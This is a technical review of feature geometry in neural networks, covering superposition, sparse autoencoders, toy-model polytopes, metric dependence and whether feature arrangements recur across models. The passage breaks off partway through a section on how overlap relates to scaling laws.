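# Feature geometry in sparse models and the search for universal structure across networks

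## Feature directions, overlap and what "universal" could mean

Feature geometry is the study of how a neural network arranges the properties of its input in its internal states. A language model turns each piece of text into lists of numbers, and each layer computes new lists, called its activations, from the previous ones. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers can ask which direction corresponds to "this text is in French", which directions are close together, and which are at right angles. Universality is the claim that the answers recur in other networks, such as ones that started training from different random numbers, have a different design, or are many times larger.

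In the 2015 paper *Convergent Learning*, Yixuan Li and colleagues tested whether different networks learn the same features. They trained copies of one image classifier from different random starting points and paired neurons that responded alike to the same pictures. Some neurons had close partners in the other copies and some had none. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues named this idea "universality". They proposed, as one of three claims they called speculative, that analogous features form in different models and on different tasks, and they pointed to curve detectors found in several image networks. Both works looked mainly at single neurons. Single neurons are mostly a poor unit for studying features in language models, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now look for directions instead.

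### Features as directions

A feature, here, is a property of the input that a network represents. The usual working assumption about features is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it this way: each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. With directions w₁, w₂, … and strengths f₁, f₂, …, the activation vector is

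h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Only this last step is linear. Whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its letters. The hypothesis is consistent with this because it concerns how the activations represent the answer.

The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", though how well this works depends a good deal on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on an early collection of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one. The survey also describes a case where the result depended on the choice of feature. Researchers trained a small network on records of the board game Othello, then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to read off the board. Probes for "black disc or white disc" were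 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my disc or your disc" were 99% accurate. The network had represented the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than colour.

Some features are not single directions. Several language models place the months of the year around a circle, which requires a plane. The claim that all features are directions is therefore false as it stands. The weaker claim that many are has a lot of support, though, as Lee and colleagues complain, it is very hard to refute.

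### Three features in two dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. A layer of a language model has a few thousand dimensions and seems to represent many more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. The overlap between two directions of unit length is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them.

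Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Put three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Every pair has an overlap of −½. Suppose an input contains feature 1 alone, at strength 1. Reading the activation vector along w₁, by taking the dot product, gives 1, as it should. Reading along w₂ or w₃ gives −½, although neither feature is there. This false signal is interference. In general the reading for feature i is its true strength plus a contribution from every other active feature:

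reading of i = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

In this example the interference is negative, and a ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it. Two numbers can then represent three features without error, as long as only one feature is active at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU both features appear at half their strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. An input with none of the features also gives zero, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

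Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features can interfere with each other. This interference does little harm when features seldom occur together and more when they often do. It is weaker in layers with thousands of dimensions than in a two-dimensional plane, because random directions in high-dimensional spaces overlap only slightly.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

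The example supplied the directions, but in a trained language model researchers have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which yields a list of non-negative numbers z₁, z₂, …, usually much longer than the activation vector. A sparsity rule keeps most of these at zero, either by penalizing their sum or by discarding all but the k largest. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a bias plus z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Training lowers the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, subject to the sparsity rule. The vectors d₁, d₂, … make up the dictionary. Each entry is an SAE feature, and its decoder vector is the direction that most geometric studies measure.

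An SAE feature is an estimate, and it can be wrong even when the SAE scores well. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE may split one feature of the network into several dictionary entries. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

The word "sparse" has several meanings in this literature. Features are sparse when each input contains only a few of them, which is a property of the data. An SAE is designed to use only a few dictionary entries at a time, whether or not the network's own features are sparse. A mixture-of-experts model is sparse in its computation because a router sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. In a weight-sparse network, most connection weights are zero. Much of the evidence on feature geometry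 comes from applying sparse dictionaries to ordinary dense language models, which have neither experts nor mostly zero weights.

### A table that ignores coordinates

Suppose two networks both represent "this text is in French", one along (0.1, −0.7, …) and the other along (0.4, 0.2, …). Comparing these lists entry by entry is pointless, because a layer can do the same work with its coordinates reordered or, in many architectures, with its whole space rotated, as long as the following weights are changed to match. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features that lie along the two axes of a plane, one neuron for each. Rotating the plane by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and the plane holds the same information.

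Statistics that depend on coordinates can mislead. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examined a method that counts the important dimensions in a layer by comparing the data with a copy in which each coordinate is shuffled separately. Karasan changed the coordinates of five language models without changing their outputs, and a median of 26% of the yes-or-no decisions based on the count flipped. Repeating the shuffle with a new random seed, without changing the coordinates, flipped none of 1,200 decisions.

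The remedy is to record the relations between directions instead of the directions themselves. The Gram matrix is the table of all dot products, with wᵢ·wⱼ in row i and column j. For the three features above, it has 1 down the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. Rotating all the vectors together does not change their dot products, and reordering the coordinates only changes the order in which the same terms are added, so the table stays the same. Its size depends on the number of features, not the width of the layer, so a network with 768 dimensions and one with 4,096 can give tables of the same shape. But before comparing two tables, one has to match the features so that row 5, for example, stands for the same feature in both.

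Representational similarity analysis (RSA) turns this into a score. It builds a table of pairwise similarities between the same items for each network, lists the entries above each table's diagonal, and correlates the two lists. Suppose one network gives cat–dog 0.8, cat–car 0.1 and dog–car 0.2, and another gives 0.6, 0.0 and 0.1. The values differ but rise and fall together, so their correlation is almost exactly 1. The method has a long record in neuroscience, where nobody can match individual neurons between brains. Similarity tables agree closely between people, and even between people and monkeys, as *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) recounts. Any such score still needs a null baseline, the value that unrelated networks would get.

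The items in RSA can be features, in which case it compares two Gram matrices. More often they are inputs, and each network's similarity table then depends both on how its features overlap and on which inputs contain which features. In the extreme case where both networks represent the same features, all at right angles and of equal length, the similarity of two inputs depends only on the features they share. The networks' input tables then agree perfectly, and all of the structure in those tables comes from the data.

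### Angles depend on the choice of metric

A deeper objection, which also applies to the Gram matrix, is that the angle between two features can change without changing what the network computes. Suppose the features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can insert a shear, a linear map that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), and have the next layer begin by undoing it. The angle between the features falls from 90° to 45° and their overlap rises from 0 to 0.71, but the network's computation stays the same. Elhage and colleagues make the same observation about word vectors, where applying a random linear map and putting its inverse into the following weights gives an identical model.

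Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how inserting a map and its inverse changes the geometry of hidden states in two small image classifiers. In one that reads handwritten digits, this left every prediction unchanged but changed the cosine between pairs of hidden states by 0.13 on average. About eight of each state's ten nearest neighbours remained among the ten. In a classifier of photographs, a map that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of states. Cain inserted these maps by hand, so the experiment proves that equivalent networks with different angles exist, but it doesn't test whether training would produce them.

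The shear is equivalent to keeping the vectors fixed and changing the inner product. Measuring ordinary angles after applying a map D gives the same result as measuring angles between the original vectors with uᵀGv in place of u·v, where G = DᵀD. The angle between two vectors therefore depends on the choice of inner product, and the ordinary dot product is one choice among many. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about the last layer of a language model, where the model's behaviour determines the state, in principle, only up to an invertible linear map.

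Some researchers respond by choosing a better way to measure angles. The causal inner product is designed to put concepts that can vary independently at right angles. It uses the inverse covariance of the vectors a model uses to score candidate next words, and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to languages inside a model. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) builds a similar metric from 100,000 activations per layer on Wikipedia text. With the ordinary dot product, the angles between representations had shifted away from 90° because the vectors shared a dominant direction. The new metric centred the angles close to 90° in several model families and at different depths.

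A metric of this kind does undo the shear, but it overcorrects. A line of algebra shows that any two uncorrelated features in a plane, whether at 45° or at 10°, come out at exactly 90° when measured with the inverse covariance of the activations they produce. Orthogonality under such a metric can therefore result from the metric itself rather than from anything the network learned. Lee and colleagues report the same objection from the literature, that whitening, the operation behind these metrics, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts are not independent.

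Only some geometric measurements are independent of how we choose to measure lengths and angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts the common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. Every invertible linear map preserves the dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another. Angles stay the same only under rotations and uniform rescaling. Lengths and distances stay the same under rotations but change under any rescaling.

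### What narrows the freedom in real networks

Real networks are not free to shear their activations wherever they like. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output, and a normalisation step usually stands between this stream and the next computation. The common variant called RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation leaves that size alone. The shear above makes (0, 1) longer by a factor of √2 and leaves (1, 0) as it was, so the normalisation now divides different inputs by different amounts, and no fixed matrix afterwards can repair the damage. As Karasan sets out, an RMSNorm model allows any rotation of the stream once its learned per-coordinate scales have moved into the neighbouring weights. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates and allows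 only rotations that keep the all-ones direction in place. (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm model in RMSNorm form, which lifts that restriction.)

So the shear is not available in the residual stream, where much of the work with SAEs takes place, and angles there do not depend on which of these equivalent versions of the model we choose. In attention heads, they can. Attention depends on the dot products between query and key vectors, and Yao and colleagues point out that a matching map on the keys can cancel any invertible map on the queries. Rotary position encoding, which many models use, restricts these maps to rotating and scaling separate planes, but they can still change cosines.

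Normalisation makes the angles within one network well defined, but it is no reason to expect the same angles in a second network. Any such reason has to come from training, and the obvious candidate is weight decay, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Suppose the two layers around the shear were both identity matrices, so that their squared weights summed to 4. Inserting the shear and its inverse raises the total to 6, while a rotation and its inverse leave it at 4. Weight decay therefore penalises this shear but not rotations, which do not change angles anyway.

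Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that in two-layer linear networks without a penalty on the weights, the same input-output map is compatible with almost any table of similarities between hidden states. In one of their solutions, the hidden states trace the outline of an elephant. They also prove that if the weights have the smallest possible norm, the data determine the table completely and only a rotation remains free. Earlier simulations in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* are consistent with this. Two linear networks that started from small random weights ended with nearly identical similarity tables but quite different neurons, while two that started from large weights ended with different tables as well.

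In work on superposition, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that writes a feature into the activations from the vector that reads it out. Reading works if each readout vector is nearly orthogonal to the other features' writing vectors, even if the writing vectors overlap heavily with one another. Garg and colleagues construct cases where all the writing vectors point in almost the same direction, with overlaps of 0.9 or more, and a linear readout still recovers every feature with small error as long as few are active at once. Bounding the vectors' lengths rules out these cases. If all lengths are at most 1, then as the error approaches zero, each feature's writing and reading vectors coincide and different features become orthogonal.

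It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The theorems about similarity tables concern linear networks, and even there different pressures select different geometries. Braun and colleagues show that penalising the hidden activations and the readout weights, instead of all the weights, also fixes the table, but generally to a different one. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, get a unique geometry with no weight decay at all. In their linear model, the noise of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, leads networks of different width and depth to the same representation up to rotation and scale, although almost all equally good solutions lack this property. They add that the balance this noise favours often conflicts with the one weight decay favours, and a real training run has both. Yao and colleagues recommend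 treating a geometry as specific to the run studied until someone shows that it is stable across seeds and training runs.

### What a claim of universality can assert

Two networks can have several different things in common, and the word "universal" covers all of them.

| Claim | What the networks have in common | Changes of coordinates that leave it intact |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | A feature in one network has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs | Any invertible linear map |
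| Shared relations | Angles or distances among matched features agree | Rotation; for angles, uniform rescaling too |
| Shared statistics | A summary such as the average squared cosine agrees, with or without matches | Rotation and uniform rescaling |
| Shared subspaces | Matching groups of features fill subspaces of the same dimension, such as a plane for the months | Any invertible linear map |

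Two networks can share features without sharing the relations between them. In the sheared network, both features are still present and respond to the same inputs, but the angle between them is half as large. Shared statistics don't require any matching features, and they are the easiest to get by chance, because two large sets of random directions in the same number of dimensions will have nearly the same average squared overlap.

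A comparison that is unchanged by every invertible map can be too permissive to be informative. Yao and colleagues repeat a known result that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs in the comparison, a score invariant to all invertible maps generally cannot distinguish any two networks. Results can also depend on angles because of how SAEs are trained. An SAE could absorb a shear and keep exactly the same codes, but its squared-error loss would change, so a new SAE trained on the sheared activations may learn a different dictionary.

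A claim of universality also has to state what differed between the things compared. Retraining the same network from a new seed tests whether a pattern was an accident of the starting point. Retraining only the SAE leaves the network unchanged, so any disagreement comes from the SAE. Changing the architecture or scale is a stronger test, because a pattern can be stable across seeds and still be specific to one architecture or size. Training data is the hardest to vary. Different companies usually train their language models on much of the same web text, so if the angle between two concepts is similar in two models, the similarity may be due as much to the shared text as to the networks.

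## Polytopes in toy networks

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so the geometry that researchers measure may come partly from their measuring tools. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the features themselves. They generated artificial data, trained a very small network to compress it, and read the feature directions from the weights. The directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The idea that feature geometry follows rules began with this result. Because their features are known, toy networks also provide the clearest test of whether the rules recur.

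### The data, the model and the loss

Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the basic version the features are independent of one another. The network has a hidden layer of m numbers, with m smaller than n. A matrix W compresses the input x to h = Wx, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

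x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so WᵀW is the Gram matrix from the previous section. The list b holds one bias per feature. The output depends on W only through the Gram matrix. Training minimises the average over inputs of

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. There are three possible outcomes for a feature: training can leave it out (Wᵢ = 0), give it a dimension of its own, or make it share dimensions with others.

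With five dense features and two hidden dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features, at right angles to each other. When the features were sparse, it represented all five in a pentagon.

### Why the ReLU makes superposition pay

Without the ReLU, this model never benefits from superposition. The linear version keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much like principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

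The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension, and can be worked out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. One option is to give the dimension to feature 1 and always output the same number for feature 2. The best constant is the mean, p/2, which makes the expected loss the variance of feature 2, p/3 − p²/4. The other option is an antipodal pair, with the two features in opposite directions. The hidden layer then holds x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both outputs are correct when at most one feature is active. When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is p²/3.

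At p = 1/20, the antipodal pair gives a loss of 0.0008 and dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.016, about 19 times as much. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, and for denser features dropping one gives a lower loss. Without the ReLU, the antipodal pair has twice the loss of dropping a feature at any p.

Elhage and colleagues made the same kind of comparison while also varying the importance of the second feature, and trained ten networks at each setting. Both the calculation and the trained networks had sharp boundaries between ignoring the second feature, giving it the dimension, and sharing the dimension between both features. They call this a phase change, because the best solution jumps as the sparsity or importance changes smoothly. Their list of candidate solutions was incomplete. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the version without biases, which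 shows another regime where two dense, important features both end up with weights near 1/√2, so the network stores a blend of them.

For larger networks, it helps to group inputs by how many features are active. When features are very sparse, most inputs that have any active features have only one. If only feature i is active, any other output j should be zero, and the network produces ReLU(xᵢ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). As with the three directions at 120° in the previous section, a negative overlap adds no error. A positive overlap does add error. If the overlap is small, a negative bias can cancel it, but it also shrinks the true signal.

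### Fractions of a dimension

The main experiment used 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 hidden dimensions. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, but not smoothly. The number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at 1 at first, then at ½ over a wide range of sparsity. At ½, the features formed antipodal pairs.

To look at features one at a time, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

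Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to unit length and the sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1, and one that the network ignores has D = 0. For directions of unit length the numerator is 1, which gives:

| Arrangement | Overlaps with the other directions | Sum of squares | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | −½, twice | 1 + 2 × ¼ = 3/2 | 2/3 |
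| Tetrahedron | −⅓, three times | 1 + 3 × ⅑ = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 0.309, twice; −0.809, twice | 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 5/2 | 2/5 |

The trained features clustered at these four values, at 0, and at 3/8, which belongs to the square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted by 45°. Each non-zero value is a number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them. Shi and colleagues show that dimensionality is the same quantity as "capacity" in separate work by Scherlis and colleagues, who proved that the values for all features sum to at most m. Features reach that limit if they form tight frames in orthogonal subspaces. A tight frame is a set of vectors that covers its space evenly, meaning that the sum of their squared overlaps with a unit vector is the same whichever way it points.

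Random directions would not give these clusters. In 30 dimensions, the squared overlap of two random unit vectors averages 1/30, so 60 random features would each have a D of about 1/(1 + 59/30), or 0.34, with some scatter. The trained networks had 60 features at almost exactly 0.5. But different shapes can have the same D. Five vectors of equal length in a plane each have D = 2/5 whether they form a pentagon or a triangle plus two perpendicular vectors, so the Gram matrix is needed to tell the two apart.

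### Points on a sphere

The Thomson problem is to find how electrons, which repel each other, will arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues noticed that their network solves a version of it. If the feature directions have unit length, the biases are zero and one feature is active at a time, the only loss that depends on the arrangement comes from pairs with a positive overlap, and it grows with the square of the overlap. So the directions behave like points that repel each other only when the angle between them is less than 90°. On single-feature inputs, a regular triangle therefore has the same loss as many irregular ones. Any difference in loss between them must come from the rarer inputs with several active features.

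With 30 hidden dimensions, the solutions split into small polytopes in orthogonal subspaces rather than forming a single complicated shape. The Thomson solution for five points, for instance, is a triangle around the equator and a point at each pole. It has five features in three dimensions, an average of 3/5 of a dimension per feature, but the features clustered at 2/3 and 1/2 because the poles are an antipodal pair at right angles to the triangle. Geometers call a shape built this way a tegum product. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the network benefits from the split because features in different factors cannot interfere, which limits the total interference on any one feature.

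Part of this follows from a standard lemma of linear algebra. If no two vectors in a set have a positive overlap, the set splits into mutually orthogonal groups, and a group that spans d dimensions has at most d + 1 members. Representing m + k features in m dimensions without positive overlaps therefore takes at least k orthogonal groups. At most 2m features can fit this way, and at that limit every group is an antipodal pair. This would explain why the plateau at ½ is so wide, since any feature beyond 2m causes positive interference. The pentagon and the square antiprism, whose fractions are below ½, do contain positive overlaps.

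Elhage and colleagues wrote that this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

### Uneven and correlated features

Real features are not equally common, so Elhage and colleagues took the pentagon, with each feature active 5% of the time, and varied how often one feature was active. The other four directions moved away from that feature's direction when it was active more often and toward it when it was active less often. When the feature became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the network no longer represented that feature. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, so this is another phase change.

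Correlations between features affect which ones end up next to each other. Elhage and colleagues found that features that are active together lie at right angles, in separate factors, when there is room. With less room, they lie close together, with positive overlaps. With still less, they merge, and the network represents only their sum. Features that are never active together tend to end up opposite each other, where their interference is negative and the ReLU removes it.

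In one experiment with six features in three correlated pairs, very sparse features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged until the solution matched PCA. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within a set were nearly orthogonal even though the network as a whole was in superposition. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the same kind of ReLU network arranged correlated features in a circle when the hidden layer was very narrow and in antipodal pairs when it was wider.

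### Runs that stop at different polygons

The published pentagons do not come from typical runs. Elhage and colleagues found the two-dimensional case very hard to optimise, so they trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to the other runs. They derived an exact formula for the loss with two hidden dimensions and one active feature per input. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero and training can stall. The square needs no bias, the pentagon needs a bias of −0.28 and the hexagon needs one of −0.62. This fits the lemma above, that a plane can hold at most four directions without positive overlaps.

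With six features, a pentagon leaves one out and has a loss of 0.069, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.048. Chen and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent from slightly disturbed squares and from 400 other starting points. The runs levelled off at several variants of the square and the pentagon, some of them irregular, and sometimes dropped from one to the next. They did not observe any run going from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon's loss is 30% lower. Because they chose the starting points to make transitions between shapes easy to see, the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary random start would end at each shape. They do show that identical networks trained on identical data can settle in different geometries, though the set of possible shapes is the same from run to run.

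Chen and colleagues conjecture that, for more than eight features, a regular polygon with all the features at its corners is a critical point only if the number of features is a multiple of four.

### Changing the activation function

The argument for antipodal pairs relies on the ReLU and on features that are never negative. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and uses feature values that are as likely to be negative as positive. In this network, an overlap of −1 is as harmful as one of +1, but small overlaps of either sign do little harm, because the cube of 0.1 is 0.001.

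The best geometry is then very different. With the cube and d hidden dimensions, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner constructed d³ directions whose overlaps are all at most a constant divided by √d, forming one large, nearly perpendicular set with no small polytopes in it. For very sparse features, they proved that this construction lowers the loss by about as much as any weights can, and by roughly d² times as much as weights without superposition. Their result concerns the best solution, and they doubt that gradient descent would find anything so structured.

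Changing the loss has a similar effect. Scherlis and colleagues used a quadratic objective, which Shi and colleagues report favours one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms several small ones. Under that objective, sharing dimensions helps only when the feature values have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Fitting many features into few dimensions therefore does not always produce small polytopes.

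### Several experts instead of one network

Mixture-of-experts networks have a different architecture but can be trained on the same data. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) gave each of E experts its own W and b, and trained a router to send each input to k of them. They first repeated the phase-change experiment with two or three features and one or two hidden dimensions per expert. With a single expert, which is the dense network, they found the same sharp boundaries as Elhage and colleagues. With two or three experts, the boundaries mostly became gradual, so the sharp phase change is a property of the dense model. At intermediate sparsities, some experts had no clear boundary, and similar settings could leave a feature ignored, sharing a dimension or with its own dimension, in no obvious pattern.

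Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that network sparsity, the ratio of active experts to all experts, governs superposition in these models. Their phase-change experiment fits this conclusion: one expert was active at a time, and features shared dimensions less as the total number of experts grew. Their comparison at equal total size fits it less well. For 100 features, they compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with four experts of five dimensions, ten of two, and twenty of one. The number of features per dimension fell towards 1 as the number of experts increased. But the ratio of active to total experts was 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25, so it hardly changed and can't account for the trend. The number of experts and their width changed together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them was responsible. The dense network also had a lower loss at every sparsity, though the gap narrowed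 as experts were added.

The dimensionalities of all features, summed over all experts, still came to roughly the total number of hidden dimensions, as in a dense network. The experts use their dimensions just as fully, but with fewer features, and features in different experts cannot interfere with each other.

Some related evidence comes from language models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that a single neuron inside an expert often predicts a concept almost as well as a larger group of neurons, while single neurons in dense models do much worse. Less superposition would produce this result, but so would features that line up better with individual neurons, and testing one neuron at a time can't show which is responsible.

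### Training against attacks

An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to cause a large error. Superposition makes such attacks easier because an attacker can slightly change many features that overlap with a target feature, and their interference adds up. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions on an equal mixture of normal and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks represented fewer features per dimension than normally trained ones, but Gorton and Lewis describe the geometries as "strikingly similar". They judged this by eye, from diagrams that link overlapping features, and reported no similarity score or null baseline. They also found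 that vulnerability to attack dipped around the sparsity where features form antipodal pairs, so it seems to depend on how features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same set-up at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90 and found that adversarially trained networks drop more features. In a second experiment, Elimadi made 70 of the 100 features 30 times smaller than the rest, to stand for features that an attack can easily disrupt. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level. Omitting a small feature adds 900 times less to the squared loss than omitting a large one, but that alone can't explain the result, because at the two highest sparsities normally trained networks dropped none of the small features.

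Elimadi also reports that the overlaps of each remaining feature with all the others sum to nearly −1, and takes this as a sign of antipodal pairs. But the sum is also exactly −1 in a triangle, a tetrahedron or a regular pentagon, because the directions cancel. The measurement therefore indicates that the remaining features are in balanced arrangements, but does not identify which arrangements.

These experiments compare networks through diagrams and totals. Testing whether an attack designed for one network works on another is more demanding, because the same features must interfere in both. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks transfer because correlations in the models' shared data constrain how features can be arranged, which leads different models to develop similar patterns of interference.

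### All the overlaps at once

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) offers a single explanation for the fractions and the orthogonal groups. It studies F = WWᵀ instead of the Gram matrix WᵀW. F has one row per hidden dimension and does not depend on how the features are numbered. Each eigenvalue of F is the total squared length of the features along its eigenvector. If three unit-length features form an equilateral triangle in a plane and two more form an antipodal pair perpendicular to it, F has the eigenvalue 3/2 twice, for the plane, and 2 once, for the pair's line. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities of the features in the triangle and the pair.

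Their main theorem is that when a network reaches the limit on total dimensionality, ΣDᵢ = m, its features separate into orthogonal groups that each form a tight frame. Each Dᵢ is at most WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ, and these upper limits always sum to m. If the dimensionalities also sum to m, every feature must reach its own limit, which happens only when Wᵢ is an eigenvector of F (or zero). The groups are orthogonal because eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, using 50 levels of sparsity and two seeds per setting. Total dimensionality was close to m throughout, with the largest shortfalls at high sparsity, where a few features were spread over several groups.

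This explains much of the list of polytopes, but not all of it. A network whose features all form antipodal pairs has F equal to twice the identity matrix, but so does any other tight frame with two unit vectors per dimension, even if it contains no antipodal pairs. Ivanov and colleagues note that being a tight frame fixes the shape only for simplexes (d + 1 features in d dimensions, such as the triangle and the tetrahedron). For the other polytopes, they have to examine the symmetries of each group's Gram matrix.

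The 3,200 totals should also be compared with a null baseline of random unit vectors. In m dimensions, two random vectors per dimension reach about two-thirds of the limit, and ten per dimension reach about 91%. A total near m is therefore close to what chance would give when a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. It is much stronger evidence in networks with only one or two features per dimension. The polytopes with the fewest members also appear in those networks.

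### What recurs, and what the uniform data hide

ReLU networks with independent, equally common features generally follow the same rules. They nearly fill their hidden space, avoid positive overlaps where possible, and separate features into small orthogonal groups. Mixtures of experts also nearly fill their hidden space. The specific polytopes depend on more factors: the ReLU, non-negative features, a squared-error loss, nearly equal feature frequencies, and, to some extent, chance during training.

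Uniform data also limit the conclusions about universality that can be drawn from the toy results. If all the features are interchangeable, the data don't determine which ones end up opposite each other. Suppose two networks with different seeds each arrange the same 60 features into 30 antipodal pairs. Their Gram matrices are identical up to renumbering, but the probability that a given feature has the same partner in both networks is only 1 in 59. When the features are matched by meaning, the overlaps between features in one network are therefore almost uncorrelated with those in the other. In the previous section's terms, the networks share statistics but hardly any relations.

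The relations can recur only if something makes the features unequal, and correlations are the most likely candidate. Elhage and colleagues considered identifying neurons that respond to several features by checking whether the groupings of features differ between models. They noted that this would work only if the groupings were random, but in their experiments with correlated data, the correlations strongly influenced which features shared dimensions.

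## Near-orthogonality in language models

The polytopes in toy networks involve large overlaps, such as −1 in an antipodal pair and −0.81 between non-adjacent corners of a pentagon. Most overlaps in language models are far smaller. In a model of width m, whose activation vectors have m dimensions, the squared overlap between two directions averages roughly 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports this pattern in four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and uses it to explain why larger models predict text better. But random directions follow the same rule, so the pattern alone is not evidence that the models learned anything.

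### How much random directions overlap

If one unit vector lies along the first axis and a second points in a random direction, their overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m in size, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, and large ones are very rare. In 768 dimensions, fewer than one random pair in ten million has an overlap beyond ±0.2.

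### Overlap as an explanation of scaling laws

A language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as a power law of model size. Liu, Liu and Gore asked whether interference could explain this. They used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, and their main change was to make the features equally important but some much more frequent than others. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 hidden dimensions, with one feature active per input on average.

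Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, the penalty on large weights. With positive weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, and the vectors of the other features shrank to almost nothing. They call this weak superposition. With negative weight decay, which pushes each feature's vector towards length 1, every feature kept a vector. They call this strong superposition.

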